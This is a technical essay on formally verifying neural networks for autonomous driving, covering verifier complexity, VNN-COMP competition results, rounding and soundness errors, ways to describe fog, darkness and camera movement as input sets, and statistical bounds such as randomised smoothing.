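In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues showed that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that always found one quickly, whenever one exists, could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

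One of those other problems is 3-SAT, and it fits into a surprisingly small network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Let the inputs $p$, $q$ and $r$ range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-p-(1-q)-r\big)$$

outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false, and 0 if any of them is true. To rule out in-between values such as 0.5, the network also computes $p-\mathrm{ReLU}(2p-1)$ for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. An input that makes all these terms zero satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always tell whether there is such an input would be a 3-SAT solver.

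The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020, includes a task built this way. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 three verifiers gave the right answer for all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables, while PyRAT did so for 59 and nnenum for 44. Most queries may therefore still be quick to settle even though the problem is NP-complete. But NP-completeness rules out a fast method that settles every query on every network, so a developer can't know in advance that the proof for a particular driving network will finish.

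If every additional neuron split doubles the work, adding computing power allows few further splits. A thousand graphics cards running for a week provide about six million times as much computation as one card running for 100 seconds, but that is enough for only 22 more splits.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent speed-up. The bound usually improves with each split in a sequence, so the verifier can find where the proof first succeeds without checking every split. It jumps ahead by increasing distances until the proof succeeds, then searches backwards. For a sequence that succeeds after 100 splits, this takes about 14 bound computations instead of 100. Many sequences are much shorter, and they share steps, so the average running time fell by only 17 to 30% on 500 queries about small image classifiers. In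 the worst case, where each extra split doubles the running time, a 30% saving offsets about half a split.

### Bounding one neuron at a time

Verifiers avoid exponential computation by accepting looser bounds, but methods that treat each ReLU separately can tighten these bounds only so far. The tightest convex shape around a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by a straight line and below by the ReLU's two linear pieces. For the two-neuron example, no method that uses one such triangle per neuron over the whole input range can prove an upper bound below 1.125, although the true maximum is 1.

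In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues brought the known single-neuron methods into one framework and computed the best bounds any method in it could give, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For image classifiers, these bounds were not much better than those of fast methods like CROWN. A wide gap remained between the changes the methods could prove harmless and those an attack could show to be harmful. Faster or cleverer tuning within this framework therefore won't close most of the gap.

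A verifier can get past the barrier by considering several neurons together. In the two-neuron example, the sums always satisfy $z_1-z_2=1$. A ReLU never grows faster than its input, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\le 1$, and this inequality gives the exact maximum. α,β-CROWN looks for useful inequalities across neurons, called *cutting planes*, and also splits neurons. Finding useful inequalities is hard because a layer with a thousand neurons has almost half a million pairs, and only a few of them help.

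Bounds get looser as networks get deeper. The example can be extended to ten identical pairs of neurons in a row by rescaling each pair's output $y$ to $2y-1$ before feeding it into the next. The true output range remains $[0,1]$, but the width given by interval arithmetic doubles with each added pair, from 2 after the first to 1,024 after the tenth. Optimised lines, applied to one pair at a time, give a width of about 2.5, which is still well above the true width of 1 for a network of only 20 neurons. Wide ranges in early layers also make later neurons look unstable when they aren't, so the verifier may have to split more neurons.

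### Training networks to be easier to verify

Engineers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each image, while *certified training* reduces the largest error that bound propagation allows over a small set of inputs around each image. The resulting networks tend to have fewer unstable neurons, so a verifier can prove tight bounds for them quickly.

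Networks trained to be easier to verify are less accurate. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, on which ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma et al., 2024) reports a network with about 80% accuracy. It proves that the network labels about 63% of the test images correctly even if every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, or about 3%, accuracy falls to about 53% and the share with a proof to about 35%.

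Some of this loss may come from imperfect training methods, but some is unavoidable. A night-time photograph of a pedestrian in dark clothes might differ from one of the same empty road by no more than 3% in any pixel. A proof that the network still reports a pedestrian after any change of up to 3% would then also cover the photograph of the empty road. Either the network reports a pedestrian who isn't there, or the proof fails. Engineers who want claim A for distant or poorly lit objects therefore have to accept a proof that covers only smaller pixel changes.

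A developer could probably use certified training to make a driving network that is easier to verify, but the proof would apply to a less accurate network. This matters for claim B because a company that puts accuracy first may have little reason to use that network in its cars.

### What verifiers solved in competition

VNN-COMP is the best public measure of what verifiers can do. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, the strongest of these had a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Each task has a total time limit of six hours, which typically leaves between 20 seconds and a few minutes per query. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

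α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as it has every year since 2021. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95%, but 1,080 of these were about two text classifiers with just 128 hidden neurons each. Without them, the share is 92%. The tasks below, some from a second track, are more informative about driving. All results are α,β-CROWN's.

| Task in 2025 | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled | Share settled |
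|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 64.5% |
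| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 62.5% |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | Not given | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 | 84.7% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 | 95.6% |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of the queries about transformers less than a thousandth that size. Some of the VGG-16 queries change only one pixel. A single pixel affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, so the verifier can treat nearly all of that layer as constant. Other queries change all 150,528 input values, but there are only 18 VGG-16 queries in total. These proofs therefore don't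 show that a verifier can handle every network of that size.

ACAS Xu, the field's oldest standard task, shows how much faster verifiers have become on networks of a fixed size. Its 45 networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed between seconds and days per query, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows MATLAB users how to run the verification. But a car's camera produces millions of inputs instead of five.

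The task with generated images is closest to the distance errors in claims A and B. As in *Generate and Verify*, the verifier analyses an image generator and a perception network together. It has to prove that the estimated distance to a vehicle stays within a range slightly wider than that of the true distance. It can settle every query because only five numbers vary, the distance and four that control the surroundings. The images are at most 64 pixels wide. Even so, 12 of the 21 answers were counterexamples.

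The object detector is a shrunken version of YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in photographs. The original normally takes images of 416 × 416 pixels, while the competition's version takes 52 × 52, one sixty-fourth as many, and has a much smaller core. The property is also modest, requiring only that at least one box still detect the same object with enough confidence. A proof therefore rules out one kind of missed object but doesn't limit the error in the box's position. These 61 proofs come close to claim A, although the network appears to be a general object detector rather than one for road scenes.

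Among the image tasks closest to driving, the traffic-sign networks have the highest share of settled queries, but none of the results is a proof. Nearly all their weights are either +1 or −1, which makes the networks small enough for cheap hardware, and the best one labels 96% of German signs correctly. The task tests three networks on three images each, with pixel changes of five sizes, for a total of 45 queries. Only two remained unsettled, so α,β-CROWN must have found counterexamples for at least seven of the nine queries at the smallest size. A better verifier couldn't certify the networks in those cases, because the pixel changes do alter their answers.

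The vision transformers matter because many recent driving models are transformers, a type of network that repeatedly compares parts of its input with one another. The two in the competition have two or three layers, whereas large models have dozens. The permitted change is 1/255, a single step of pixel brightness. The two networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a proof that the label stays the same has limited value. The task's designers removed images for which a simple method could already prove this, and images for which an attack had found a counterexample. The 62.5% therefore measures progress on hard queries and does not estimate how often a proof would succeed on a random photograph.

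The Collins Aerospace network is the only one in the table whose input is as large as a real camera image. The tools found counterexamples for all six of its queries, so none of them proved a property of a network with an input that large.

### Four years of the same tasks

The VNN-COMP tasks closest to driving have barely changed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the transformer, traffic-sign and YOLO tasks under their 2023 names, with as many queries as in 2025. Thirteen tools took part, up from seven a year earlier, and α,β-CROWN came first again. At least half of the entrants voted to include these three tasks in the main track, which suggests that more tools can now handle such networks. A new task on adaptive cruise control has 50 queries about one network.

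α,β-CROWN settled 2,285 queries in the main track in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *VNN-COMP 2024 Report*) and 290 more in 2025. But the track grew from 12 tasks to 16, so the increase doesn't show that the tool improved. In both years, the organisers suggested that future competitions include tasks designed to track progress from year to year.

A team at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build vibecheck, the verifier that placed second in 2026, in two months. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its success shows that building a strong verifier now takes much less labour, but it is weaker evidence that verifiers will soon handle larger networks, since most of vibecheck's methods were already known.

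Ladner and colleagues also included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that came ninth. It searches for counterexamples, then tries once to prove the property using optimised linear bounds, without splitting. Its developer wanted to find out which tasks have become too easy to distinguish good verifiers from ordinary ones.

### How large driving networks are

Carmakers rarely publish the sizes of the networks in their vehicles, but research models give an idea. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski et al., NVIDIA, 2016) describes a steering network that drove a test car on public roads. The network has about 250,000 parameters and takes images of 66 × 200 pixels. It is smaller than the traffic-sign classifiers in the competition and has about four times as many inputs as the Tiny ImageNet classifier. A verifier could at least try to prove claim A for such a network today.

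Networks have since grown much faster than the competition's tasks. ResNet-50, a common starting point for research on camera perception, has about 25 million parameters. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion, which is 40,000 times as many as the 2016 steering network and more than 130,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's transformers. At two bytes each, its weights would take up 20 GB, almost all the memory of the graphics card used in the competition, and the verifier also needs memory to store its bounds.

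Large images also make tight bounds harder to get. A camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels produces 6.2 million colour values per frame, over 700 times as many as the cut-down YOLO receives, and many driving networks process several cameras and several moments at once. A bound that lets all these values vary independently would be very hard to prove and unrealistic, since fog does not change each pixel separately. Claim B concerns physical disturbances, which a few numbers may be able to describe. The results for the generated images and ACAS Xu suggest that verifiers work best in such cases. This is the main technical reason not to dismiss claim B, although the largest network in the generated-image task has less than 1% of Alpamayo's parameters.

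### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Verifiers have bugs, so the certificates they produce can be wrong. The 2025 competition tested for this with a task called SoundnessBench. Each of its 50 queries was built to have a hidden counterexample, so any proof must be wrong. NeuralSAT, which ranked second overall, reported 12 proofs, and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own developers had built the task.

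For most other queries nobody knows the right answer, so the organisers can detect a wrong proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. After allowing for small rounding differences, they counted 20 wrong or unsupported answers from CORA, 19 from NNV, 17 from NeuralSAT and two from PyRAT. PyRAT's two came from a task on indoor scenes in which the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. SobolBox had 437, but it relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "proofs" as unsound. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none. The 2024 figures were higher, with 403 for Marabou and 281 for NeuralSAT, but they are a poor measure of soundness because they include missing counterexamples and, as Brix and colleagues note, correct answers in the wrong format.

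The allowance for rounding made a large difference in 2025. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum back to $10^8$, but $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Graphics processors and ordinary processors add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on the machine that ran the tool but not when the organisers repeated the calculation on different hardware.

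This led to contradictory results on the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, where NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples. The two tools must have disagreed on at least 19 queries. The organisers penalised neither tool when they checked the counterexamples strictly, but when they allowed a difference of one millionth, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. NNV may have used its statistical method here, which may also explain why it reported 71 proofs out of 72 on the YOLO task, more than α,β-CROWN.

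In 2026 the organisers changed the rule to require that the input of a counterexample lie exactly within the permitted set, and they recompute the output with fixed software. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference calculation also involves rounding. Even PyRAT's developers claim to account for rounding only on an ordinary processor, not on the graphics processor they used in 2026.

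A difference of one millionth is irrelevant if the distance bound is 5 m. It matters more for labels, where a tiny difference between two scores can decide the answer. It can also grow when engineers compress a network. Car computers often store weights as 8-bit or 16-bit numbers to save energy. A proof about the original 32-bit network doesn't carry over to the compressed version unless someone also bounds the difference between the two. Claim B therefore requires a proof about the network as it runs in the arithmetic of the car's chip.

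An independent checker would help with software bugs. If a verifier wrote out each step of its proof, a much smaller program could check the steps without repeating the search, and an authority would only need to trust the smaller program. Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. However, the proofs can be very long. A counterexample is a single image, whereas a proof by branch and bound has to cover every piece of the input set, and there can be millions of pieces even for a small controller.

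## Describing fog, darkness and camera movement as a set of inputs

A verifier proves a property only for the set of inputs it is given, so somebody has to define that set, which is hard for pictures of a road. No formula separates the pixel patterns that show a pedestrian from those that don't, and if engineers had one, they wouldn't need a neural network to find pedestrians. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a requirement that "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead are predicted as such". The requirement is easy to understand, but the images vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, and nobody knows how to describe them all mathematically.

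For claim B, a developer needs a disturbance set that includes the images fog, darkness or a bumped camera would produce, leaves out most others, and is simple enough for a verifier to handle. Faster verifiers don't help with this *specification problem*. Claim A avoids it by starting from photographs that already exist.

### Sets that treat each pixel separately

Most published proofs use a *pixel ball*, which lets every pixel value in an image move up or down by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. This describes sensor noise reasonably well but nightfall poorly. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a lane marking has the value 0.8 by day and 0.2 at night. A ball around the daytime image then needs $\epsilon\ge 0.6$ to include the night image. But once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.5, the ball around every image includes the grey image in which every pixel is 0.5. Any two balls therefore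 overlap, so the conflict between the pedestrian in dark clothes and the empty road arises for every pair of images that need different answers. Ghalan and colleagues also object that a ball big enough to include a night image contains images no camera can form.

Small balls have the opposite fault of leaving out realistic images. If the camera turns just enough to move the edge of a black-and-white sign by one pixel, some pixel values change from 0 to 1. The new image looks the same to a person, but it lies outside every ball around the original with $\epsilon$ below 1.

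In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried pixel balls on a small robot car with a real camera. They trained a network with about 234,000 parameters on 385 photographs of a Lego road, to find the centre of the track in images of 112 × 112 pixels. For one image, they let each normalised pixel value change by 0.001. The verifier NNV could guarantee only that the network's estimate of the centre would lie between pixels 9 and 107 horizontally and between pixels 19 and 97 vertically. At 0.01 the limits spanned the whole image. Adding the robustness requirement to the training didn't narrow them. The limits may be wide more because NNV's bounds are loose than because of the network, whose real output might hardly move, but a car can't steer by them either way. Bukhari and colleagues also point out that they could state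 the property only around images they already had, so new images have no guarantee.

### Formulas for light, fog and camera movement

Engineers can instead describe a physical change with a formula that has only a few adjustable numbers. A change in contrast $c$ and brightness $b$ turns each pixel value $x_i$ into

$$x_i' = c\,x_i+b .$$

The original values $x_i$ are fixed, so each new value is a weighted sum of $c$ and 1, plus $b$. An engineer can therefore put this step in front of the network as an extra layer. The verifier then has two inputs instead of thousands, and it can cut their ranges into small pieces. But darkness doesn't affect every pixel alike. No single pair of $c$ and $b$ can describe the simulated night that Ghalan and colleagues used, because the car's headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker.

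Fog has a standard formula too, named after Koschmieder, which mixes each pixel with the grey value $A$ of the fog:

$$x_i' = t_i\,x_i+(1-t_i)\,A,\qquad t_i=e^{-\beta d_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to whatever pixel $i$ shows, and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. With 150 m of visibility, as in the example for claim B, $\beta$ is about 0.02 per metre, and a car 40 m away keeps about 45% of its contrast. An ordinary photograph doesn't record these distances, but a simulator can supply them.

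Ghalan and colleagues tested the formula in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area of the image. But their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they dropped the formula. Analytic models of night failed in the same way. An engineer therefore can't judge a disturbance set only by how realistic its images look, and also has to check that the network responds to them as it does to the real condition.

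Camera movement is sometimes easier to describe exactly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) shows how the image of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a road marking, changes when the camera moves or turns. Each pixel in the new image comes from a point in the old one, so its value traces a curve as the camera angle changes. The method draws straight lines above and below a sample of points on this curve, then uses the curve's Lipschitz constant to shift the lines outwards until they enclose the whole curve, including the parts between the samples. The verifier takes the shifted lines and a range of angles as input.

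If the camera only turns, without changing position, the formula holds for any scene, flat or not. An engineer could therefore describe the half-degree camera misalignment in the claim B example almost exactly, apart from the strip at the edge of the picture that the original image didn't show. The network must still be certified on the resulting set of images. For the traffic-sign networks from VNN-COMP, Durand and colleagues couldn't certify a single image against turns of up to 5° or shifts of up to 1 m. This may be partly due to the verifier's limits, since 178 queries ran out of time, but the same networks also did badly against pixel changes. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the share of images they could certify fell from 76% for turns of up to 1° to 25% for 5° and zero for 10°.

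Two of the researchers work at Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, and one of the networks tested in the paper decides whether a runway is visible. The researchers certified 16% of test images against camera shifts of 10 cm, and 1% against turns of 1°. Nobody had trained this network to be robust, so better figures are probably possible.

MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP task, uses networks that sort objects in indoor scenes into 20 classes, with camera shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the images have 32 × 56 pixels and the permitted turns include 0.00025°. A misalignment of half a degree is 2,000 times larger. Ladner and colleagues kept the task in 2026, with radii of this size. The organisers list 5,376 varying inputs, one for each colour value in the image, so the verifier apparently receives a separate range for each pixel instead of one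 number for the camera's position. This would explain why the movements are so small, since larger ones would bring back the problems of the pixel ball.

### Image generators in front of the network

When no formula describes a scene, researchers can use an image generator, as in *Generate and Verify*. Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz, who developed Reluplex), Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for a small aircraft that steers itself down a runway using a camera on its wing. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, shrank them to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and trained a generator to imitate them. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two free values for variations such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

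Joining the generator to the steering network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. They used these bounds to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width, as long as it isn't pointing too far off course.

Katz and colleagues checked which views the proof leaves out because the generator can't produce them. They computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. They found that one generator produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out every view that contains a dash. But they ran the check on the images used to train the generator, so it doesn't show how well the generator covers new ones. All of the images also came from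 the same 200 m of one simulated runway.

Katz and colleagues also changed the set after seeing early results. The generator made flawed images when its two free values were near the ends of their range, from −1 to 1, so they cut the range to ±0.8. This was reasonable, and the distances to the training images hardly changed. But letting a developer shrink the set after seeing where the proof fails is risky for a certificate, because a real danger could be removed along with the flawed images. The set should be fixed in advance, like the photographs in claim A.

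The two free values have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what weather or lighting a range of ±0.8 stands for. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces such values with physical quantities for lighting and weather. This is an advance for claim B because an outsider can compare ranges of physical quantities with a published ODD.

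They tested the idea on a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, using CARLA images of 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an older greyscale image generator built by Cai and colleagues, their method gave an answer for every cell, whereas the earlier method left 38% undecided. But that generator's images are poor, scoring only 0.449 for structural similarity (1 means identical) against images it hadn't trained on. It gets the average brightness about right but loses the shapes. The complete result therefore applies to images that look little like the simulator's, and even less like a real road.

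The new colour image generator scored 0.823 with less than 1% of the older one's parameters. Using it, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498, leaving 1,825 undecided after 550 hours of computation on a high-end graphics card. The simulated car needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s even with full braking, so no controller could have avoided the obstacle in most of the cells with crashes.

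Akinwande and colleagues also compared three networks for estimating the distance to the obstacle. In about ten hours per network, the method proved 120 cells safe with a simple network that was off by 0.38 m on average, but only 10 with a larger transformer-style network that was off by 0.17 m. A carmaker would prefer the more accurate network, but it is harder to verify. The researchers state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

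### Two roads, four networks and three kinds of bad visibility

Ghalan and colleagues did without a generator in their September 2026 study of steering networks. They rendered each scene twice in CARLA from exactly the same camera position, or *pose*, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or under a low sun. They then let the verifier consider every blend of the two images:

$$x(s)=x^{\text{clear}}+s\,\big(x^{\text{cond}}-x^{\text{clear}}\big),\qquad 0\le s\le 1 .$$

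The strength of the condition, $s$, ranges from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (full strength). The verifier varies only $s$, and a plain version of CROWN gives tight bounds once the range of $s$ is split into 16 pieces.

The simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, drove on a highway loop and on an urban arterial road at a constant 20 mph, with the network controlling only the steering. For each road, the team trained one network on clear images alone and another on all four conditions. Like Waymo's student models, these networks learned from a larger one, which the team never verified. The two highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The two arterial networks, which needed larger images to drive well, have 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs.

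A bound on steering is of little use without a limit to compare it with, so the team worked out how much steering error would push the car out of its lane. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves

$$\frac{3.500-2.164}{2}=0.668\text{ m}$$

on each side of a centred car. Suppose the steering angle is off by a constant amount $\Delta\delta$, in radians. A car with speed $v$ and a distance $L$ between its axles then turns too much by $v\,\Delta\delta/L$ radians per second. After $t$ seconds its heading is off by $v\,\Delta\delta\,t/L$, so it is drifting sideways at $v^2\Delta\delta\,t/L$. Adding up this drift over $T$ seconds gives a sideways displacement of

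$$y(T)=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta .$$

With $v=8.94$ m/s, $L=3.005$ m and $T=1.85$ s, the car uses up its 0.668 m margin if $\Delta\delta$ is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°. The network outputs steering as a fraction of a 70° maximum, so the tolerance is $0.84/70=0.0120$.

$T$ represents how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The team set it to 1.85 s to match the point at which cars on the highway began to leave their lane, then used the same value for the arterial.

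At each pose, the verifier bounds how far the condition can shift the network's steering from its output on the clear image. The team averages these shifts over the lap and certifies the network if the average can't exceed 0.0120 in either direction, even if $s$ takes a different value at every pose. They first judged each network by its worst frame, but this rejected networks that drove without trouble.

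The researchers also checked the certificates by driving three laps with each network under each condition at full strength. The table leaves out the clear condition, where the shift is zero by definition.

| Road | Trained on | Condition | Driven laps | Largest distance from lane centre | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left lane | Over 0.67 m | No |
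| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | Over 0.67 m | No |
| Highway | All four | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left lane | Over 0.67 m | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left lane | Over 0.67 m | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | Over 0.67 m | No |
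| Arterial | All four | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | All four | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.67 m | Yes |

### How well the certificates predicted the driving

The certificates match the driving in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial cases. The highway score is weaker evidence than it seems because the team chose both the averaging rule and the value of $T$ on that road. Only the arterial cases test the method on a road not used to develop it.

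Fog at full strength shifted the average steering of the arterial network trained only on clear images by 0.69 of the tolerance, and low sun shifted it by 0.37. A check at full strength alone would therefore have certified the network for both conditions. But the shifts were largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at $s=0.41$ in fog and 1.87 times at $s=0.60$ in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed between the test cases, and that this explains why the car left its lane in both conditions.

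This explanation doesn't fit the laps, which the car drove at full strength. There, the computed shift was within the tolerance, and the car left its lane anyway. A shift that appears only at $s=0.41$ or $s=0.60$ can't have caused that, and nobody has yet driven the car at those strengths. The two "no" verdicts agree with the driving results but rest on shifts that have little to do with them. The fog result is also fragile, because the computed ratio grows with $T^2$ and shortening $T$ by 1%, or about 0.02 s, would bring it from 1.01 to below 1. The low-sun result would hold even at $T=1.5$ s, a typical human reaction time, where the ratio would be 1.23.

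The criterion may have missed these failures because it averages error over the whole lap. The verifier examined 133 poses on the arterial, about 14 m apart. Suppose the steering is off by ten times the tolerance at ten consecutive poses and perfect at all the others. The average error is 0.75 of the tolerance, so the network would be certified even though the car would have left the lane in about 0.6 s. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another, hundreds of metres away.

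The arterial network trained on all four conditions shows a different mismatch. The verifier did not certify it for fog or night, yet it stayed in its lane in both. Ghalan and colleagues explain this well. No single strength pushes the average outside the tolerance, but the average reaches about 1.2 times the tolerance if the strength changes from pose to pose in the most harmful way. The laps did not test this because the simulator applies one strength to the whole road. The verifier's stricter test is sensible because real fog is patchy, although fog is unlikely to thicken and thin in exactly the worst places.

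The same network was certified for low sun, where it strayed 0.67 m from the centre and used up the entire lane budget, but not for night, where it strayed only 0.30 m. This is partly because the tolerance allows the disturbance the full 0.668 m, as if the car otherwise drove perfectly. This network already strayed 0.40 m in clear conditions. The two distances needn't occur at the same place, so they can't simply be added, but a sound budget would have to leave some room for the network's ordinary errors.

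### Half a blend is not half the fog

The proof covers blended images, and a blend at $s=0.5$ need not look like fog of half the density. By Koschmieder's formula, a distant object that keeps 10% of its contrast in full fog would keep $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%, at half the density, but the blend keeps 55%. The blend would need $s=0.76$ to match half-density fog for this object, but $s=0.51$ for a nearby object that keeps 90% of its contrast in full fog. Therefore no single $s$ gives the right contrast for both objects in the same picture. A blend of day and night looks more like a double exposure than like dusk. The failure at $s=0.41$ may therefore be a failure on images that no real fog would produce, and a certificate for every $s$ doesn't establish how the network behaves in lighter fog.

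Ghalan and colleagues also compare their method with driving. Ten strengths at each of 133 poses make $10^{133}$ combinations, which nobody could drive or sample, while the verifier takes a few minutes. But the quantity in question is an average, and the strength at one pose doesn't affect the shift $\Delta_p$ at another. The largest average is therefore just the average of the largest shifts:

$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_P}\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p)\;=\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\,\max_{s_p}\,\Delta_p(s_p).$$

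Running the network on $133\times 10=1{,}330$ images is enough to find the worst of the $10^{133}$ combinations, and it takes less work than the proof. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between the ten tested, which is useful but a far smaller gain than the comparison suggests.

### What claim B would still need

The study gives a verified bound for a steering network under changes that resemble weather, and the bound takes minutes to compute. The team has published the networks, images and code so outsiders can check the result, as claim B requires. The study falls well short of claim B in most other respects. The networks are small, were built for the verifier, and don't drive on public roads. The study includes no traffic and doesn't count the two intersections on the arterial. It also omits rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed images can't capture.

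The low speed also makes the task easier, because the tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 110 km/h, the speed in the claim B example, the tolerance would be about a twelfth as large if $T$ stayed the same, and a steering error of 0.07° would exceed it.

Applying the method to real roads would require more computing power and pairs of clear and foggy images that differ only in the fog. Two real drives can't provide such pairs. The team considered a public dataset of photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but rejected it because the camera position and the scene also differ between drives. Carmakers would therefore have to rely on simulated images or on generators. They would also have to cover several disturbances at once, since the example for claim B combines fog with a misaligned camera. None of these studies attempts that combination, though a verifier could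 probably handle the few extra inputs on a small network.

Matching the set to real conditions is harder, because no one can prove that a disturbance set contains the fog on a real motorway. Someone would have to take pictures in real fog and measure how often the network's output on them falls outside the proven limits. Even a certificate for claim B would then rest partly on that sample of pictures, and it would hold only as long as future fog resembles the fog in them.

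## Error bounds that hold with a stated probability

If a certificate for claim B must rely partly on a sample of pictures anyway, an engineer can reasonably start with the sample. Statistical methods run the network on many inputs and record its outputs, without analysing its weights. Their computing time grows only with the network's running time, so they can handle models far too large for a verifier. However, the resulting bound holds only with a stated probability.

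### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* gives almost the same guarantee as claim A, that small changes to a chosen image don't change its label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

1. Make copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the network on a first batch of copies. The most common label becomes the answer.
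3. Run it on a second, larger batch and compute a lower limit $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If all of 688 copies get it, $p$ is 0.99 with 99.9% confidence.
4. Compute the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The majority label is the same for every altered image closer to the original than $R$.

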